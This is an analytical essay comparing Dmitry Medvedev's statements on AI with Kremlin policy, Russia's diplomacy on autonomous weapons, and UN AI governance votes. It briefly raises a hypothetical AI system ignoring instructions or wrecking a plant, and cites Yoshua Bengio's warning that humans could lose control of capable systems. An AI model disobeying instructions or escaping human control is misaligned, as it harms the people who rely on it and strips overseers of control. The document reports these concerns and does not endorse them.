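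Medvedev's view did not move steadily from enthusiasm to alarm. In February he told interviewers that Russia must keep up, in May he told doctors that people remained in charge, and in September he wrote for his own followers that the fears were real. At the official meeting in November he raised a far milder concern, about creative abilities, which *Argumenty i Fakty* put in its headline. His apocalyptic statements appear in his posts and in talks with friendly audiences.

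### Putin and the Kremlin on the same dangers

Putin's speech of 11 December 2024 is the fullest point of comparison. According to the Kremlin's transcript, President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), he said that a growing number of experts expected strong AI in the foreseeable future. He described it as technology that would surpass humans in key activities, which is close to what Medvedev calls superintelligence. Putin's response was that Russia had a "direct duty" to take part as an equal in the global race to create it.

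Putin mentioned risks briefly, when he proposed an international session on the future of AI that would help countries respond to new challenges. He gave far more attention to what he called worldview sovereignty. He said that the principles of AI come mostly from humans, "at least for the time being", and that those humans have particular values, histories and interests, so Russia must build the technology itself. His qualification leaves open the possibility that AI may one day set its own principles. Medvedev's remark about Asimov rests on the same premise, but he took it as a reason to fear any model, including a Russian one, while Putin took it as a reason to build Russian models.

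At the same conference in November 2025 Putin again treated dependence on foreign models as the main danger and called it a question of sovereignty. But he has also expressed concern about the technology itself. In 2020 he called for AI to be handled with care, and in February 2024 he told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson that nobody could stop AI research, and that states would have to agree on rules once they recognised uncontrolled development as a threat. He compared this with the way nuclear powers had reached agreements with one another. So when Medvedev says that fears about AI are real, he is saying more bluntly something Putin has already said. The strategy also acknowledges that strong AI may do harm.

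The Kremlin's line on jobs differs in substance from Medvedev's forecast of soaring unemployment. A month before the *Expert* article, Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov told TASS in an interview that AI would "never" replace humans or become a living consciousness. He compared present worries to the uprisings in England against the first machines, which people now consider useful. Deputy chief of staff Maxim Oreshkin predicted a partnership between people and machines, especially in creative work, according to TASS's *Future belongs to human, machine symbiosis*.

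Peskov's comparison is less comforting than he intended, because many of the English weavers who broke machines did lose their livelihoods, even if later generations gained. His point about consciousness also doesn't address Medvedev's claim about superintelligence. A system doesn't need to be conscious to ignore an instruction or wreck a plant, so each man could be right about his own subject.

Putin and Medvedev also differ over where to use AI. In 2024 Putin wanted it in every sphere of life "without exception", and he expected digital platforms to spread through manufacturing and transport by 2030. Medvedev expects a catastrophe in those same sectors, at large plants and transport hubs. The two positions are compatible if the state insists on strict safety rules for such sites, and Russia has security requirements for software in critical infrastructure. But Medvedev did not mention those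 rules or ask for stronger ones. He also did not mention the tougher liability for owners of AI services that the government had cut from its bill in June, even though his post was about liability.

Medvedev differs most from official policy on whether people can stay in control of AI. Official texts, from the AI Code of Ethics to Putin's speeches, assume that they can and must. In September Medvedev wrote, perhaps half seriously, that only the machine's mercy was left, but he drew no policy from this. He has not asked Russia to give up its aim of creating strong AI or to limit the capability of its models, and in February he wanted the country to keep up.

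### Alisa the "coward"

Medvedev's best-known complaint about an AI system came in the spring of 2024, when he called Alisa, the voice assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, a coward for avoiding his political questions. The Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset, citing the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reports that he asked about a US law allowing the seizure of Russian assets and about alleged monuments to Nazis in Ukraine.

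He suggested that these evasions badly damaged trust in Yandex's products and could give the government grounds to declare its services deficient and even to name its current managers "foreign agents". That legal status brings public labelling, reporting duties and a growing list of prohibitions. This was a serious threat from the deputy chairman of the Russian Security Council, although he had no power to carry it out. Yandex's Dutch parent company was then selling the Russian business to a group of Russian investors, which left the managers more exposed than usual.

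The assistant's silence was probably a precaution. Russian law punishes several kinds of statement about the war, and a language model can phrase the same answer differently each time, so a company has good reason to make it avoid the subject. Medvedev was in effect demanding that Yandex accept that risk and have its product give answers that matched Russia's position. According to the newspaper RBK, whose report the institute cites, Russian officials had already made or received complaints that other language models' answers were not patriotic enough.

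The check on "traditional spiritual and moral values" in the 2026 AI law looks like a response to such complaints, but it would not clearly have caught Alisa, because declining to discuss American legislation is not obviously unpatriotic and breaks no law. The check applies only to models whose developers seek sovereign or national status. If the eventual test only screens for forbidden content, an evasive model would pass easily, and developers would have one more reason to make their models evasive. Medvedev would get what he wanted in 2024 only if the test required models to give the right answers to political questions.

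His complaint anticipated the direction of official policy. Putin's speech on worldview sovereignty came about seven months later, and the law's values check came two years later. The complaint probably caused neither. Putin had been criticising the bias of Western models since at least 2023, and he had his own reasons for wanting models that reflected Russian culture. In the 2024 speech he also said that algorithms must be "clear, open, and unbiased". Training an assistant to repeat the state's view of Ukraine would make that standard difficult to meet.

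## Autonomous weapons and international rules: Medvedev and Russia's diplomats

Medvedev has made only a few remarks about military AI, but Russian diplomats, who speak on their government's instructions, have argued about it in Geneva since 2014.

### Russia in the Geneva talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

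In 2023 the convention's members told the experts to draft elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that more than 70 took that view a year later.

Russia opposes a new binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In several working papers, it argues that existing humanitarian law already covers them, and that a ban would be premature because states have not agreed on a definition. It adds that such systems may be more accurate than human operators and so spare civilians. Russia accepts that people must control weapons, but it wants each state to decide how. It rejects "meaningful human control", the phrase many other governments prefer, as a political notion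 without legal content.

The argument from existing law has some force. Whatever weapon they use, commanders must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and call off attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. But the law doesn't clearly settle whether a machine may make those judgments, and a treaty's main contribution would be to settle it. The argument about definitions is weaker, since negotiators can agree on definitions while they draft. Russia's own definition adds to the difficulty because it covers only unmanned systems, other than munitions, that work without any involvement by an operator. It could exclude an attack drone that picks its own target after a soldier launches it, because the drone might count as a munition and the launch might count as an operator's involvement.

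Russia also has a military interest in autonomous weapons. Jamming in the war in Ukraine cuts the radio links between drones and their operators, which gives both armies a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without an operator. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but it is consistent with Russia's incentive to build such drones. Ukraine is developing similar technology.

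The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Russia delayed the start by disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and was still stalling on 20 November, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). Russia had also used procedure to obstruct talks in March 2022, shortly after it invaded Ukraine, when it refused to accept the expert group's agenda and the experts could meet only informally.

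The conference ended in a compromise. About 100 states had supported legal limits, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, and the Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as the opponents. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short digest of a *Guardian* report, says that the resulting mandate is for an instrument that may not be legally binding, and that Britain, France and Germany also resisted being bound. If that is right, the digest's headline puts too much of the blame on Russia. The outcome still suits Russia well, because the talks stay in a forum where it can block the result.

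### Russia's votes in the General Assembly

Russia has repeatedly been outvoted on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The first resolution on the subject passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia voted against it with Belarus, India and Mali. The second passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting against it, while China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those abstaining, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

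In December 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Russia again voted no, this time joined by the United States, which had backed the two earlier resolutions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the next resolution received 163 votes in favor in autumn 2026. That total doesn't show how Russia voted, but a change of position would be hard to reconcile with its conduct in Geneva a few weeks later.

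These resolutions are not binding. Russia has objected that they duplicate the work in Geneva, but the 2025 text mostly supported that work. It called on the Geneva group to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A state that wanted Geneva to produce a treaty would have had little reason to vote against the resolution.

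Russia has also opposed milder resolutions. In December 2025 the Assembly voted by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. The United Nations lists Russia among the five opponents, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States. Russia and the United States also opposed a resolution from that session demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This vote shows that Russia would not endorse even a non-binding demand for human control of nuclear weapons, but it is not evidence that Russia wants a computer to launch its missiles, since nuclear powers dislike any outside demand about their command systems.

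### Medvedev on human control and killing by machines

On 30 September 2025 Medvedev, speaking as chairman of the Skolkovo trustees, listed military technologies among the fields in which Russia uses AI, and he expected that use to continue. TASS's *Russia is actively using AI in military technologies* also reports that he insisted AI must remain under human control. TASS paraphrases this in half a sentence, and he seems to have meant AI in general, not weapons in particular.

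The remark fits Russia's position in Geneva, where Russian diplomats also accept human control in principle. The dispute is over what counts as control. For example, an officer might choose an area and a time limit, then let a drone find its own targets. Russia could call this human control, while many supporters of a treaty would not, and Medvedev's remark is compatible with both views.

His *Expert* article of March 2026 was more critical. According to TASS's digest, Medvedev writes that drones distance the killer from the victim and make violence resemble a shooter game, which he says lowers the threshold for using force and blurs moral responsibility. He also objects to leaving such decisions to the algorithms of autonomous combat systems, which feel no mercy or compassion. Giving machines the right to decide on human life and death, he argues, creates an "eschatological paradox", a term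 that evokes the end of the world.

The version of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons that Stop Killer Robots quotes included a very similar concern about "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts". Medvedev was repeating a concern from a text that Russia had rejected in the final vote about three months earlier.

Taken at face value, Medvedev's objection that machines have no mercy implies a requirement that a person make the decision to kill, at least when the target is human. Russia rejects such a rule. Guterres has demanded something close to it, a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Russia's case in Geneva relies on accuracy and existing law, but neither answers Medvedev's objection, because a more accurate machine would still have no mercy and a lawful attack can still be merciless.

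But Medvedev didn't draw this conclusion. TASS quotes no call for a treaty, a ban or a change in Russian practice. He could believe that machines should not make such decisions and still want to leave each government to hold itself to that standard. This would be consistent with Russian policy, but it would do little to protect people from an army whose government had chosen otherwise. None of the quoted lines concerns Russia's own drones, and the digest begins with an attack on Western "Russophobia", so he may have been thinking mainly of other countries' weapons.

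The year before, Medvedev had been willing to use a partly automatic nuclear strike as a threat. In July 2025, during a public quarrel with Donald Trump, he alluded to the "Dead Hand", a Soviet-built system meant to ensure a retaliatory nuclear strike even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The allusion doesn't strictly contradict his article, because by most accounts duty officers still make the final decision, and the system is much older than modern AI.

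### The AI race at the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council held an open debate on AI on 24 September 2025, six days before Medvedev's remarks about Skolkovo. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Guterres called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2026 and said that humans must make any decision on the use of nuclear weapons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told members that researchers still did not know how to build AI that would always follow human instructions. He warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of more capable systems.

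Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, focused on competition between states. TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity* quotes him criticising the ambition to outpace rivals with a technology "not yet fully known or controllable". He said this ambition could create existential risks for humanity, as an arms race does. According to The PH Insider's *Russia Sounds Alarm Over AI’s Negative Impact On Global Stability*, he also called AI a new factor that could affect the stability of the whole system of international relations.

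Polyansky did not want the UN Security Council to act. He said it was too early to raise the issue there and proposed other venues, including the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons. He called these venues inclusive, and they do admit many more states than the Council's fifteen members. But Russia was already resisting a binding result in Geneva, so sending the subject there was a way to keep it under discussion at little risk to Russian weapons programmes.

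In his comments in February 2026, four months after Polyansky's warning, Medvedev instead accepted the race as a fact and worried only about falling behind. Putin also wants Russia in the race, so Medvedev agrees with the president on this subject, and the diplomat's warning is the exception.

Polyansky condemned states that try to outpace their rivals, so Russia could reconcile the two by saying that it only wants to keep up. This distinction makes little difference in practice, because a country that is ahead will speed up when it sees its rivals catching up, whatever they say about their motives. Polyansky's warning would be more convincing if Russia had offered to slow its own development in return for similar limits elsewhere, but TASS reports no such offer.

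Medvedev has not always sounded more alarmed about AI than Russia's diplomats. A Russian envoy spoke of existential risk at the UN Security Council a year before Medvedev called the destruction of humanity a hazy prospect. The envoy's statement is part of Russia's official position, but it did not commit Russia to anything.

### Sovereignty and a central role for the UN

For civilian AI, Russia wants the UN to be at the centre of international discussion and each state to regulate the technology within its own borders. These aims are compatible because Russia treats the UN as a forum for governments, not as a regulator with powers over them. A central UN role also lets Russia take part in discussions that Western governments might otherwise hold among themselves.

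The BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, take a similar position. In July 2025 their leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro that supported digital sovereignty and a leading role for the UN, and emphasised the needs of developing countries. Russia could easily endorse all of this, but the statement was a political declaration from a summit that Brazil hosted, so it is poor evidence of specifically Russian influence.

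In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for this work: an independent scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and an annual global dialogue, in which governments and others discuss policy. Neither can make binding rules. In November 2026 Russia proposed its own draft resolution supporting both, and the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved it.

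According to the legal news agency RAPSI, the draft affirms the UN's central coordinating role and calls for technology transfer, stronger digital sovereignty and the preservation of cultural and linguistic diversity. It was also meant to review the two bodies' first year. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reported that the text explicitly excludes military uses and calls for preventing a few states and corporations from monopolising AI. Russia supports the new UN bodies as long as they do not deal with weapons.

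The draft passed in committee with 79 votes in favour and 57 against, though fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for it. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), relying on a UN press release, gives 47. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

Russia's deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov said that some states opposed prioritising aid for developing countries and expressing concern about the concentration of technology, and that Western governments wanted to delay decisions on sharing technology. The opponents gave other reasons. EconoTimes reports that the United States thought the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia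 and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. These governments may have had motives they didn't mention, including a wish to deny Russia a diplomatic success, but Chumakov's account leaves out most of what they said.

Some critics accused Russia of creating a parallel process, and RAPSI reports that Chumakov had to answer this charge during the negotiations. Russia makes much the same complaint about the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, so its view of parallel processes seems to depend on whether it supports the text.

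### Medvedev's proposals for international rules

At the official meeting in June 2021 where he raised possible bans on some forms of AI, Medvedev also called for Russia to take a much larger part in international discussions. TASS quotes him naming the Council of Europe, "at least while we are still there", as well as UNESCO, BRICS, the OSCE and the G20. He did not want Russia to isolate itself, despite its difficult relations with some of these bodies.

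His most specific idea was a BRICS document on AI cooperation that could eventually refer to model laws, which are templates that national parliaments can adopt, change or ignore. He suggested subjects such as driverless transport and AI in healthcare. He thought BRICS was promising because it included China and European countries had not invited Russia to discuss their own common rules.

Part of this came about. UNESCO's members, including Russia, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. In 2025 the BRICS leaders issued a statement of roughly the kind Medvedev wanted, but it contained no model laws. His aside about the Council of Europe also proved apt. Russia's membership ended in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and in 2024 the Council, without Russia, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI.

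By 14 September 2026 Medvedev sounded far more pessimistic. In his post on AI and the end of the world, he wrote that states needed to agree on common principles for regulating AI, which would give everyone at least some chance of controlling its development. But corporate greed and "the insatiability of human passions" would prevent any agreement, he said, according to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*.

Medvedev's call for common principles matches the diplomats' position, as does some of his hostility to large companies. But corporate greed is a poor explanation for the failure to agree on autonomous weapons, because governments, prominently Russia's, have blocked agreement. No company forced Russia to vote against informal exchanges on military AI. Even on civilian AI, companies can only lobby the states that vote.

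On 26 October, six weeks after calling agreement hopeless, Medvedev said that the international community needed to be presented with initiatives for regulating the technology and for helping the "world majority", Russia's term for most non-Western countries, to adapt. RIA Novosti quotes him demanding clear and transparent rules instead of conditions under which "one of the sides dictates" how others may use IT and AI. He was addressing the standing committee of For the Freedom of Nations!, an international anti-neocolonialist movement that United Russia promotes.

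Medvedev told his online followers that all they could do was hope for the machine's mercy, then told foreign allies that rules were worth proposing. The two statements don't necessarily contradict each other, since a politician can work for an agreement that he expects to fail, but the October version is much closer to official policy. Chumakov used similar language a month later, when he said that supporters of Russia's draft wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations. The timing doesn't show that Medvedev prompted the draft. Diplomats need weeks to negotiate such a text, so they had probably begun before he spoke, and attacks on Western diktat are common in Russian foreign policy.

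On 16 November Medvedev made the same complaint more harshly. *Vedomosti*, a Russian business newspaper, reported his view that AI was becoming a new tool for neocolonialists to dominate the peoples of the Global South and East. The same day, the newspaper reported that Putin had said Russia rejected neocolonialism in every form. Medvedev was therefore applying an official theme, opposition to neocolonialism, to AI.

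The slogan has a reasonable argument behind it. A country that runs its hospitals or tax offices on a foreign model depends on a supplier that can raise prices, collect data or withdraw the service. The supplier also decides which languages the model handles well. At the UN Security Council debate in 2025, several governments, including those of Algeria and Sierra Leone, independently of Russia raised concerns about unequal access or the concentration of AI in a few countries.

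But non-Western suppliers can create the same problem. Medvedev himself had counted China and two Gulf states among the countries with modern generative AI, and he wanted Russia to export its own. An African ministry that swapped an American model for a Russian one would be just as dependent on its supplier. It would be less dependent if it could run and modify the model itself, so the language on technology transfer in Russia's UN draft matters more than the talk of neocolonialism. The draft doesn't require anyone to transfer technology, though, and Russia's domestic policy on models favours Russian developers.
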